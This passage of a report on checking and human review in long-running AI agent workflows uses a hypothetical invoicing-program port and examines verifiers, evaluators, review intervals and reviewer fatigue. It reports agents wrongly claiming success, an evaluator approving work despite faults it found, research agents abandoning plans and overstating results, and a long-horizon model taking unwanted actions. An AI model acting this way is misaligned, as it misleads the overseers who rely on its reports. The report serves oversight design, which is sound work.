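The probability that all ten blocks are correct is 0.9895^10, or about 90%. Each block takes 1/0.914 attempts on average, so the agent does about 9% more work. The table shows the same calculation for other arrangements.

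| Arrangement | Runs that end correct | Extra work from redoing |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 37% | none |
| One check at the end, catching 90% of wrong results | 85% | 133% |
| Every ten steps, catching 90% | 90% | 9% |
| Every step, catching 90% | 90% | 1% |
| Every ten steps, catching only 50% | 60% | 5% |
| Every ten steps, catching 90% but also rejecting a tenth of correct blocks | 89% | 21% |

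A single check at the end is nearly as accurate as ten checks along the way, but each rejection sends the agent back to the beginning. Checking every step saves little more rework than checking every ten steps, and takes about ten times as many checks. Once the units of work between checks are reasonably small, improving the check is more useful than running it more often.

Smaller units also make mistakes easier to find, because if the previous unit passed a reliable check, the evaluator has only the latest one to search. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to locate the first mistake in a run. The best accuracy was 27% on software tasks and 32% on computer-use tasks, and accuracy fell further as runs got longer.

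The 90% figure assumes that errors are independent, that the check never rejects correct work and that checking takes no effort. The last row of the table shows the effect of false alarms. If each check takes as much effort as two steps, the extra work in the basic case rises from 9% to about 31%. Real checks can add far more. In tests with small models, *Sherlock* (Ro, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) found that some methods of verifying an output made it up to 53 times as expensive.

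Rahman and colleagues found that a wrong step made the next step roughly 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong, so checking early enough to stop the first error may prevent several others.

A shared blind spot is more serious, because extra checks don't help. Suppose in one run out of five both the worker and the evaluator treat Python and Go as rounding the same way, so the evaluator accepts the mistake in every block. Even if everything else works as in the basic case, only 72% of runs end with a correct result (0.8 × 0.9). A second evaluator built on the same model would probably accept the mistake too, but testing the invoice with 2.5 cents would expose it.

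### Which steps to check first

Ro and colleagues offer some evidence on which steps to check first when the company can't check them all. They had a model generate more than a hundred workflows, inserted faults at individual steps and measured how much the final answer worsened. Some faults changed a step's instructions, while others removed part of its context or replaced its output. Faults in the last step did the most harm because no later step could correct them. Faults in the first step were the next most harmful, since a misread instruction affected everything after it. Among the steps in between, those that combined many inputs were the most vulnerable.

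Sherlock checks steps in that order until the budget runs out. This gave better answers than spreading the same number of checks evenly or placing them at random. In the port, the company would check the final program first, then the specification and the design for handling money, and then the code that joins the modules. The joining code seems to deserve this attention because the Lua interpreter failed where its modules met.

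The main model in these experiments had only eight billion parameters, and the workflows were short. Middle steps may also matter more in a port than in these workflows, because a later step can correct a poor intermediate answer to a maths question, but no later module in an invoice program will restore a surcharge that an earlier one dropped.

Sherlock also lets the next steps start while a check is still running, and discards their work if the check fails. This cut the average time to a verified answer by 22% to 49%, depending on the benchmark. For a long run, this is sensible if the next steps only change files, but an agent shouldn't send emails based on an unchecked result.

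### Anthropic's planner, generator and evaluator

An Anthropic engineer described the best-known harness with a separate evaluator in March 2026. The engineer first used it for web page design, which has no automatic test. The engineer wrote four criteria (design quality, originality, craft and functionality) and showed the evaluator examples with detailed scores. The evaluator then opened each page in a browser, graded it and sent a critique to the generator, the agent that had built the page. A run had 5 to 15 of these rounds and could take four hours. Later versions were generally better, but the engineer regularly preferred one from the middle of the run.

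For whole applications, a planner first expanded a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. The generator then worked in "sprints", each covering one feature. Before each sprint, it proposed what it would build and how to test it, and the evaluator reviewed the proposal. The two exchanged files until they agreed on a "sprint contract". In the port, a contract for surcharges might require the program to reproduce 300 stored invoices and handle a surcharge on a credit note.

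At the end of a sprint, the evaluator used the application as a customer would and tested its database and the interfaces that other programs use. It graded the work on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any grade fell below a fixed minimum, the sprint failed and the generator received a list of faults. Some contracts were very detailed; one sprint had 27 criteria for the level editor of a program for making video games.

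The evaluator needed several rounds of adjustment before its grading seemed reasonable. At first it would find a real fault, then argue that it wasn't important and approve the work. It also tended to test only the obvious cases. In each round, the engineer read its logs, looked for judgements that seemed wrong and changed the prompt. Even after this, some bugs in less accessible features got through. Anthropic considers it much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make a generator critical of its own work, but it doesn't report how many faults either one misses.

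The engineer gave the game-maker request to this harness and to a single agent, both using Claude Opus 4.5. The single agent's program looked right at first, but the characters didn't respond to the controls. The harness produced a working game, although a wall blocked the way through one level. The harness run cost over 20 times as much. Its planner had also turned the one-sentence request into 16 features over ten sprints, so the two worked from very different specifications. A fairer comparison would have given the single agent the same specification and a similar budget for testing and repairs.

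The engineer then tried to simplify the harness. The first attempt removed so much that the results got worse, and it was hard to tell which missing parts had mattered. The engineer then removed one component at a time. Without the planner, the generator built applications with fewer features, so the planner stayed. Claude Opus 4.6 came out during this work, and the engineer dropped the sprints and moved the evaluator to the end of the build. With the new model, the evaluator was an unnecessary expense on tasks that the generator could already do reliably, but it still helped on harder ones.

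The simplified harness built the music program in about four hours for $124. The generator worked for over two hours without sprints. In its first review, the evaluator found that users couldn't move clips along the timeline and that the instruments had no control panels. In its second, it found that the record button didn't record.

All of this rests on a few runs judged by the engineer who built the harness. Anthropic reports no repeated trials or independent grading. Because the model also changed, we can't tell whether Opus 4.6 made the sprints unnecessary or Opus 4.5 could have managed without them too. The contracts and the sceptical evaluator are worth trying at the company, but these runs don't show how much either would improve the port.

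### A controlled test of plans and a final verifier

*How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026) tested planning and verification separately. The agents handled simulated customer-service tasks, such as changing an order or processing a return, and a hidden program checked whether the outcome was correct.

In the planning test, some agents received a handwritten plan for the task. Others received words from the store's policy in random order, with the same word count and formatting as the plan, to control for any benefit from extra text alone. Across 265 matched pairs of runs, covering four models and 23 tasks, the plans raised the success rate by 7.17 percentage points over the shuffled text, with a 90% interval of 1.15 to 13.36. By a rough calculation, a conventional 95% interval would just about reach zero.

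The gain was 13 points on the more complex tasks and two on the simpler ones. By model, it was about 13 points for DeepSeek Flash and Qwen, four for Doubao and slightly negative for Kimi. Without either DeepSeek Flash or Qwen, the 90% interval includes zero. There is no record of what the plans' author knew while writing them. If the author had seen the correct actions, the plans may have contained part of the answer, which an ordinary planner wouldn't have.

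A second experiment compared seven arrangements over 1,547 runs with six models. A false pass here is a wrong result that no verifier rejected, from a run that ended normally.

| Arrangement | Correct results | False passes | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 37.9% | 58.3% | $0.014 |
| Handwritten plan | 48.1% | 50.2% | $0.014 |
| Shuffled text | 38.3% | 59.6% | $0.014 |
| Rules for using tools | 41.9% | 56.8% | $0.015 |
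| Evaluator with repair | 36.2% | 57.0% | $0.027 |
| Final verifier | 40.2% | 21.0% | $0.016 |
| Plan, repair, memory, tool rules and verifier together | 35.9% | 18.3% | $0.074 |

The final verifier was very simple. It used the same model as the agent, read at most the last eight messages, each cut to 300 characters, and couldn't look at the database. It rejected 83 of 137 wrong results (61%) and 16 of 92 correct ones (17%). That reduced the share of false passes from 57% to 21%, but 48 of the 130 results it let through were still false passes. In a small trial with airline tasks, it again rejected 61% of wrong results, but also 41% of correct ones.

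This looks better than the near-chance performance Advani found on the same benchmark. One likely reason is that Zhang, Xu and Chen counted every run that ended normally as a claim of completion. Their wrong results may include runs in which the agent openly said it couldn't do the task, and a verifier can easily spot those. Advani's test included only misleading claims. So the 61% probably overstates how well such a verifier would catch an agent that confidently reports a finished port.

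With these rates, the earlier calculation gives a much less encouraging result. If a check after every ten steps catches 61% of wrong blocks and rejects 17% of correct ones, 62% of runs end with a correct result, with 27% more work. The calculation also assumes that the agent can fix a rejected block. The verifier in this study had no repair step, and the evaluator with one nearly doubled the cost without improving success.

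To weigh errors against costs, Zhang, Xu and Chen calculate the net value of an addition to the harness as

NV = V × ΔP + L × ΔF − ΔC

where V is the value of a correct result, ΔP the increase in the chance of getting one, L the loss from a false pass, ΔF the reduction in the chance of a false pass, and ΔC the extra cost of running the models.

Suppose the invoicing company uses an agent to amend customers' orders, and each false pass costs it $50. On tasks that changed orders or accounts, the verifier reduced false passes by 48.38 percentage points and added $0.0079 per run. It only ran after the agent had finished, so it couldn't make more results correct, and ΔP is zero. The net value is

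50 × 0.4838 − 0.0079 = $24.18 per run

The formula leaves out the cost of dealing with rejections. The verifier rejected 43% of all results, including correct ones. If a person spends $5 worth of time on each rejection, that costs about $2.16 per run and leaves a net value of $22.02. If each false pass costs only $2, the same expense turns the verifier's value of $0.96 per run into a loss of $1.20. The verifier breaks even when each false pass costs about $4.50.

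Leaving out the cost of rejections, a handwritten plan is worth more than the verifier if a false pass costs less than about $5, and the verifier is worth more above that. The combined arrangement avoided hardly any more false passes than the verifier alone, and its extra cost was twelve times as high. For software such as the port, where a wrong tax rule can affect thousands of invoices, these figures are a reason to pay for verification first. But a rejection doesn't reverse anything the agent has already done, so the check has to come before any payment or message goes out.

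### When every attempt agrees

Another way to check a result is to have agents do the same task several times and compare the answers, but agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. In *VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 attempted each of several hundred banking, consulting and legal tasks ten times. When all ten attempts gave the same value, that value was wrong 34% of the time. When they differed, at least one was right in 74% of cases, but the most common value was right in only 47%.

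Their harness therefore runs two investigations. One searches the source files for evidence to settle points on which the attempts disagree. The other looks for mistakes that all the attempts share, such as reporting revenue in dollars when the source gives it in euros. The investigations run in separate contexts, so neither agent sees the other's work. A third agent, also in its own context, then receives both sets of findings, chooses the best attempt and corrects it.

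Across five benchmarks, this raised the average score over a single attempt by 6.2 points with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 6.4 with Opus 4.8. With Opus, looking only at disagreements raised the score by 4.7 points, and looking only at shared claims raised it by 3.0. Putting both investigations in one context lowered the average score by 0.8 points with either model. This drop is small, but it occurred on all five benchmarks with both models, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone. When an evaluator with the same files and tools chose between attempts without this procedure, the score rose only about half as much.

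Shared mistakes remained hard to find. The second investigation never rejected a claim that all ten attempts had right, but it accepted many that were wrong. In about 70% of those cases, it had checked a correct intermediate result, and the mistake was in a later step. Removing written advice on typical mistakes lowered the score by about two points. When the model revised this advice after seeing its own failures, it added a warning that repeating a calculation and getting the same answer doesn't confirm the answer.

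The method is expensive. Choosing an attempt with Opus cost $3.92 per task, and correcting it brought the total to about three times that. This excludes the ten attempts themselves, which add nearly $40 per task, since the project's 26,000 attempts cost over $100,000, or nearly $4 each. Running the whole port ten times would be hard to justify, but the company could have ten agents independently write the rules for money and rounding. It could then have one agent investigate the differences and another test the assumptions they share.

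### When to stop

The final check should start when the agent reports that it has finished. The port is done when a script the agent can't change confirms that every hidden invoice matches, the specially written invoices pass, and the protected files are intact. An evaluator can look for stubs and missing features first, but its approval shouldn't be able to override a failed comparison.

The company also needs a limit on retries, because repeated attempts give wrong work more chances to get through. Suppose the agent translates a difficult module correctly in only 5% of attempts, and the check misses 10% of wrong ones. If the agent keeps trying until something passes, the result is correct with probability

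0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 34%

So about two thirds of the accepted modules would be wrong, even though the check catches nine mistakes in ten. After three rejections, say, the harness should set the module aside for a person, record what the agent tried, and continue with work that doesn't depend on that module. If the module later passes, the company should test it on new invoices, because the agent has had several chances to adapt its code to the old ones.

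A run can also end because it has used up its time or money. In that case, the harness should deliver the saved state that did best on the final check, which may not be the latest one, along with a list of the invoices that still fail. It should label this result as unfinished, even if the agent claims in its last message that the work is done.

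## Placing human review

Setting a failed module aside for a person only helps if someone reviews it. During an overnight run, that may not happen until morning, after the agents have built other modules to work around the missing one. The workflow therefore has to specify when a person reviews the work, what they review, and what the agents do in the meantime.

A person can enter a run at six kinds of review point:

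| Review point | Purpose | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving the plan | Catch a wrong approach before any work depends on it | The run can't start until someone has read the plan | The plan is sound, but the agent departs from it |
| Approving single actions | Stop a harmful command or payment before it happens | One interruption per action | The reviewer approves by habit |
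| Answering the agent's questions | Settle something that the specification left open | Someone has to be available at unpredictable times | The agent waits for hours |
| Looking in at intervals | Notice that the work is going in the wrong direction | The reviewer has to work out the state of the run each time | Late discovery, if the intervals are too long |
| Reviewing the result | Decide whether to accept the finished work | Grows with the amount of work | Late discovery, or skimming because there is too much to read |
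| Sampling finished work | Notice a fault that recurs across many units or runs | Small, and easy to adjust | The sample misses rare faults and finds others after they have done harm |

In the Go port, sampling would suit the 200 small functions. If 10 of them contain the same fault, a random sample of 20 has a 66% chance of including at least one of the 10.

### What the published advice rests on

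GitLab, which sells a software development platform, considers the plan the most valuable thing to review. By the time an agent has written the code, it has settled the approach, the scope and the assumptions. A reviewer may then find mistakes in the code but will rarely reverse a bad plan. GitLab therefore wants a person to approve the approach, the success criteria and the edge cases first, with the later code review serving as a lighter confirmation. It also advises against heavy reviews of small, reversible changes, because teams learn to avoid them. The argument is sensible, but GitLab supports it only by citing what "some teams" do and gives no figures.

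Amazon's cloud division, AWS, spreads reviews more evenly. Its *AGENTSUS01-BP05 Adopt specification-driven tasks for frontier agents and long-running workflows* recommends pausing after the agent has planned, after it has gathered information and after each major phase. At each pause, someone decides whether to continue, change or end the run. The advisory firm Gartner, whose guidance ITmedia (2026) summarises in Japanese, distinguishes reviews before an action, during a task, before anyone uses the output, and on a sample of completed cases. It adds five triggers for human review: low confidence, a sensitive subject such as a legal matter, an attempt by the agent to exceed its permissions, a large financial or business effect, and a fixed sampling rate. Neither the AWS guidance nor ITmedia's summary cites data.

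A developer writing on slhck.info steps in after the agent has explored the problem, before major architectural decisions, at handoffs and before releases. He prefers written handoffs to compaction partly because they give him a natural time to question assumptions before the next session.

These recommendations all include reviewing early and matching the effort to the stakes. They differ on how much to rely on the plan, and none provides a comparison that would resolve the difference. Gartner's confidence trigger needs care because agents that wrongly report success will often fail to report doubt.

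Published workflows don't seem to follow the advice closely. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) examined 6,003 public templates for n8n, a tool for automating office processes, and found human approval steps relatively uncommon. The templates are mostly for short jobs such as drafting emails, and users may add approvals when they adapt them.

### Approval by habit

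Requiring a person to approve every command takes a lot of their attention. If an overnight run executes 1,000 commands and each approval takes ten seconds, the reviewer spends about 2.8 hours on approvals and has to stay up to give them.

People also stop reading permission prompts. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents. By June 2026, 62% of users had bypassed permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed.

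Most commands are harmless and deserve approval, and plans may contain more to object to, so neither the approval rate for commands nor the rejection rate for plans shows how carefully people review. To test attention directly, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

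The testers worked in a test environment with no data of their own to lose, so developers on real projects may be more careful. Testers who click through quickly also reach the fiftieth prompt sooner, so some of the decline may come from a change in who was still answering. Anthropic published the study to justify replacing most prompts with an automatic classifier, which gives it an interest in the result. Willison accepts that constant confirmation doesn't produce safe behaviour, but he wants more independent evidence that the classifier resists attacks. For the port, it is safest to assume that a tired person approving hundreds of commands offers little protection.

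Older research on supervising machines found something similar under narrower conditions. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), volunteers carried out flight-simulation tasks while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. They missed more of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied, but they detected failures well when monitoring the gauges was their only task.

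The experiment tested short sessions with faults that anyone could see on an engine gauge. A reviewer of the port has to understand code and may be looking for a wrong rounding rule that looks correct, so undivided attention might help less. But the reviewer can spend an hour on a decision and rerun the program, which the volunteers couldn't do. The finding about other tasks seems most likely to carry over, because people who supervise agents usually have other work open.

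### Questions that nobody answers

An agent can also decide for itself when it needs a person. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 500,000 moments at which Claude Code stopped and 500,000 at which users interrupted it. Claude sorted the reasons, and these were the most common:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing context or a correction | 32% |
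| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | The requirements had changed | 5% |

Vague requests and missing access account for a quarter of the stops, and a company can prevent many of these by checking the specification and the agent's access before the run. A plan review can also settle some of the choices between approaches, but others only arise during the work. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This suggests it recognises some difficult decisions, though the data don't show whether it asked at the right moments.

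Experienced users let Claude Code run without any approvals in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for newer users, but they interrupted it more often, in 9% of turns rather than 5%. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That may be right, but turns without approval prompts probably also run longer, which gives users more chances to interrupt.

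These figures mainly describe people who are present while the agent works. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and even the 99.9th-percentile turn lasted about 45 minutes. In an overnight run, a question asked at 1 a.m. might not be answered until 9 a.m., and the agent would lose eight hours.

Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* describes approvals that can stay open for months without keeping the agent running. Its example code for expense claims sends a reminder after four hours and escalates to a manager after 24. In a 12-hour port, those settings would use up a third of the run before the first reminder, and the run would end long before the manager was notified.

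Guessing is often better than waiting for a reviewer, as long as someone can undo the result. Suppose the agent has an 80% chance of guessing correctly and a wrong guess means eight hours of rework. Guessing loses 1.6 hours on average, while waiting until morning always loses eight. The agent should save the current state before guessing, list the guess for the reviewer, and keep the code that depends on it separate where it can. Actions that can't be undone, such as emailing a customer, should still wait for review.

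### Finding out at the end

A person who reviews only the final result may not discover until the last day that a run went wrong at the start. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished research papers. The questions were how far researchers can control the personas of language models, and how to detect when the data given to a model for tables no longer resembles the data it was built for. Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8, had $3,000 for model use and additional money for experiments, and worked for five days plus a one-day extension. The researchers who wrote the two original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

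They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had handled the engineering well, including hundreds of experiments, though the researchers repaired the harness once. The agents' research judgement was much worse. They dismissed promising ideas after small, weak tests and then presented the negative results as substantial findings.

The mistakes started early. The agent on the persona question had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours exploring three methods. It quickly tried the first, saw some positive results, ignored the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. The other agent committed to its main finding 40 hours earlier than it had planned. Both abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction afterwards, although they finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

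Kirgis and colleagues had tried to prevent this. They forbade the agents to start writing during the first 48 hours, but let a subagent lift the ban if it judged the exploration sufficient. They also had the agents send their drafts to AI reviewers. The agents' own review tool never recommended acceptance, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.

This case supports early review but counts against relying mainly on the plan. The agents' initial ideas closely resembled those of the original authors, so an expert would probably have approved them. Someone checking the work after six hours could have compared the persona agent's log with its plan and seen that two of the three methods were missing. That comparison takes much less expertise than judging the final paper.

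We can't tell whether such a review would have saved either project, because nobody tried it. The researchers intervened three times, to fix the harness, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing, but never to change the research direction. Two papers are also a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different harness, though, and nearly all the same failures appeared.

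OpenAI reports that people intervened at least once in over half of its successful internal research tasks worth four to eight hours of human work. The figure leaves out tasks with an uncertain outcome. It also doesn't separate necessary corrections from unnecessary ones, so it doesn't show how many tasks would have failed without a person, or when during the task the help mattered. Some interventions may not have been corrections at all, since in Anthropic's data 14% of interruptions came from users who had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves.

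### How often to look in

A simple model, similar to Young's formula for saving, can help with the interval between reviews. Let c be the cost of one review, r the number of serious errors an hour, w the cost of each hour of misdirected work, and T the hours between reviews. Reviews then cost c/T for every hour of running. On average, the agent works in the wrong direction for T/2 hours before somebody notices an error, which costs wT/2. With r errors an hour, the total cost per hour is

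c/T + r × w × T/2

The two parts are equal at the cheapest interval, which is

T = √(2c / (r × w))

The table assumes that a review costs $50 and that a serious error arises once every ten hours (r = 0.1).

| Cost of an hour of misdirected work | Cheapest interval | Reviews and errors together, per hour of running |
|---|---|---|
| $30 | 5.8 hours | $17 |
| $50 | 4.5 hours | $22 |
| $300 | 1.8 hours | $55 |

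The middle row corresponds to the port's budget of $600 for 12 hours. The last row might apply if engineers have to untangle everything the agents built on a wrong decision. The rows are illustrations, and the company would have to estimate r from its own earlier runs. As with saving, a rough estimate is enough, since reviewing at half or twice the cheapest interval raises the total cost by only 25%.

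Missed errors make more difference. If a reviewer has probability q of catching an existing error at each review, the average time to discovery rises from T/2 to T × (1/q − 1/2). With q = 0.5 and the figures in the first row, the cheapest review interval falls from 5.8 to 3.3 hours and the total cost rises from $17 to $30 an hour.

Frequent, hurried reviews can cost more overall than less frequent, thorough ones. If a hurried review costs $25 and catches half of the errors, while a thorough one costs $50 and catches them all, the total cost is $21 an hour with hurried reviews and $17 with thorough ones, each done at its best interval. Reviewers also tend to overlook the same thing twice, which would raise the total for hurried reviews further.

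The model also treats errors as equally likely throughout the run. If major decisions come at the start, the first review should come sooner. If the error rate is four times higher in the early hours, the interval in the $30 case falls from 5.8 hours to 2.9. The two research agents made their decisive mistakes within the first ten hours of a six-day run, which fits this pattern, though two runs are too few to establish it.

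### Actions that need approval beforehand

The formula treats the harm from an error as proportional to the hours it goes unnoticed, because somebody can undo the work once they find it. But a payment to the wrong supplier may cost the full amount immediately. In that case, a review ten minutes later is no more useful than one ten hours later, so a person has to check the payment before it goes out.

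Approval beforehand is worthwhile when

p × q × L > a

where p is the chance that the action is wrong, q the chance that the reviewer notices, L the loss and a the cost of the approval, including any delay. For a $20,000 payment with a 1% chance of error, a reviewer who notices half of all errors saves $100 on average. If the same reviewer has become so used to approving that they notice only 5%, the saving drops to $10.

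This is a strong reason to ask for approval rarely. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million actions through its programming interface, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, a run of 1,000 actions would contain eight that need a decision, few enough for a person to read properly. But Claude judged which actions were irreversible, and the sample covers all kinds of use, so the share in a given run could be very different. When a run contains many similar actions, such as the 600 payment reminders, one person can approve the whole list before the harness releases it.

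A company can't list every harmful action in advance. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. The model's persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions, and it failed in ways that OpenAI's existing tests hadn't captured. OpenAI paused access, developed new tests, and began monitoring entire runs. It also gave users more visibility and control before restoring limited access.

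A monitor that follows the whole run may detect commands that are harmful together even though each looks harmless alone. A person approving commands or a fixed list of forbidden actions is likely to miss these. The monitor can also alert somebody between scheduled reviews.

### Reviewers have a queue

The interval formula assumes that a reviewer is free when a review is due. If several runs share one reviewer, some of them have to wait. In the simplest queueing model, requests arrive at random, the time each review takes also varies randomly, and one person deals with them in order. If ρ is the share of the reviewer's available time that reviews take up, the mean wait before a review begins is

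ρ / (1 − ρ)

measured in average review times. At 50% load the wait is one review time, at 80% it is four, and at 95% it is 19. With half-hour reviews, that means waiting for half an hour, two hours and nine and a half hours. At 100% or more, the queue keeps growing.

Doubling a reviewer's load from 45% to 90% raises the average wait from 0.8 to nine times the length of a review. If a company reviews each run every 5.8 hours, for half an hour at a time, one run takes up about 9% of the reviewer's time. Nine runs take up nearly 80%, which leaves the reviewer some spare time, but if the requests come at random, reviews still start about two hours late on average. If each hour an agent spends working in the wrong direction costs $30, this delay adds about $6 to the $17 that reviews and errors already cost per hour of running.

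Scheduling reviews by appointment removes much of this wait, because the queue comes largely from random arrivals. Sharing a queue between two reviewers also helps. With each at 80% load, the same model gives an average wait of 1.8 review times instead of four. Both reviewers then have to know enough about every run, which is hard to arrange in a company with only one expert on its invoicing rules.

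### What happened when output doubled

Real reviewers seldom let a queue grow without limit. They can shorten each review, or let work through without one. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, observed both at a medium-sized software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. (A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues can review before someone merges it.)

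The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. He et al. estimated the effect of AI on output by comparing each developer's monthly pull requests before and after that developer began using AI tools, then subtracting the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and continued to rise with use. By April 2026 the average active developer produced 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

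The company's total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice the load. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests with | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
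| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Since the total also tripled, these shares imply that about nine times as many pull requests had no human review. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. Nearly all of the extra reviewing was therefore approval without comment, the kind of review most likely to be done out of habit.

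The share of changes that developers merged stayed almost the same, and the share they later reversed didn't rise. The missing reviews may never have found much, or the harm may not have appeared yet. He et al. conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but their measures miss incidents, defects in changes that nobody reversed, and code that becomes harder to maintain. In an invoicing program, for example, a wrong tax rule could go unnoticed until an audit.

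The figures on review also have weaker support than those on output. They describe one company over time, with no comparison group. The company was enthusiastic about AI and did not limit what developers could spend on the tools. Human review declined across the company, but AI-written pull requests were no less likely to receive it than others by the same author in the same month. The volume of work therefore seems a more likely cause of the decline than special trust in AI code.

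The evidence from open-source projects is less consistent. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed pull requests in more than 2,000 AI-related code repositories. About 80% of pull requests without traces of AI had a formal review by another person, and the median gap between these and pull requests with such traces was 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few very active contributors accounted for much of it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by people together with AI closed without an explicit review. Developers who owned little of the code, whose changes one would expect to need more attention, got their pull requests approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did.

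All three studies concern pull requests that people submit one at a time. The median pull request at He's company had 61 changed lines by the end, so the port's 40,000 lines equal about 650 of them arriving within a day. Nobody at the company is likely to read that much code carefully.

### Spending a few reviews on the port

The company therefore has to choose what its reviewer reads. For a 12-hour port with one competent reviewer, four reviews would be a reasonable start:

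1. Before the run, the reviewer reads the plan, especially the rules for money and rounding, the list of permitted libraries and the actions that the harness will hold for approval. This follows GitLab's advice and the finding that users often reject plans.
2. After about an hour, the reviewer compares the log with the plan and looks at the first results of the invoice comparison. The research agents' early departures from their plans are the main reason for this review.
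3. About four and a half hours later, the reviewer goes through the decisions that the agents recorded, the modules they set aside, and any change of approach. The interval comes from the formula with the port's budget.
4. At the end, the reviewer reads the results of the final check and the code that handles money, and samples the rest.

At $50 each, these reviews add $200 to a run that may cost $600. The company also has a reason to start the run in the morning, so that the first two reviews fall within working hours. If the run starts at 6 p.m., the reviewer would need to check it at about 7 p.m. and 11.30 p.m., or the agents may build on an early mistake all night.

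At each review, the reviewer should be able to continue, redirect or stop the run, and should write the decision into the handoff so that the next session doesn't reverse it. A short list from the agent of what it decided and why also helps. The reviewer should check a few entries against the files, because the list may leave out an important mistake.

After several runs, the company can adjust the schedule. AWS suggests loosening the specification if a workflow always passes its reviews. That is reasonable if the work is good, but a reviewer who approves everything by habit produces the same record. To tell the two apart, the company can occasionally put a known error into a copy of the work, such as an invoice that is one cent off, and see whether the reviewer finds it.

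## Why so little of this has been tested

The company can plant one wrong invoice in a copy of the work in a few minutes, but it would need hundreds of complete runs to find out whether one whole workflow is better than another. The cost of those runs is only one reason so much advice on long runs still rests on trial and error.

### What a fair comparison would cost

Suppose the present workflow succeeds in 60% of runs and somebody proposes a change that would raise this to 70%. The company would do many runs with each version and compare the success rates. The number of runs it needs with each version is

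n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference that doesn't exist to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of finding one that does. For 60% and 70%, this comes to

n = 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.21) / 0.01 = 353

or 706 runs in all. The music program that Anthropic had its agents build cost $124 and took about four hours. At that rate, the comparison would cost 706 × $124 = $87,544 and take 706 × 4 = 2,824 hours of running time. With twenty runs going at once it would be over in six days, so money is the bigger obstacle.

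| Improvement to detect | Runs with each version | Cost of both versions | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% to 65% | 1,466 | $364,000 | 11,700 hours |
| 60% to 70% | 353 | $88,000 | 2,800 hours |
| 60% to 80% | 78 | $19,000 | 620 hours |
| 60% to 90% | 29 | $7,000 | 230 hours |

A small experiment could detect a change that rescues most failed runs, but most measured gains are small and take larger experiments to detect. In OneDayAgent, for example, decomposition and verification each added 3.3 points.

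The formula assumes independent runs that either pass or fail. A finer score, such as the share of tests passed, can reduce the number of runs needed. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), which repeated one coding task many times, estimates that detecting a model upgrade takes about 21 runs of each version, and telling the coding agents apart takes 39 to 113. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) looked at nine papers on methods that improve agents automatically. The median reported lead of one method over another was 3.4 points, which takes between 5 and 23 independent runs per method to confirm, depending on the benchmark. A quarter of the leads were 1.2 points or less, and those take 33 to 181 runs.

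What gets repeated also matters. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) had models revise their own harness twice, in 27 independent series, and scored the results on a set of puzzle games. The smallest average change it could reliably detect was about 6.5 points. Testing every version ten times instead of once would have cost another $145,000, but even unlimited retesting would only have lowered that threshold to 5.9, because the series differed so much from one another. Similarly, if the company runs more invoices through one finished port, it learns more about that port but very little about the workflow that produced it.

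Without repeated runs, a chance result can look like progress. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an experiment in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model, with up to $10,000 per run. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise.

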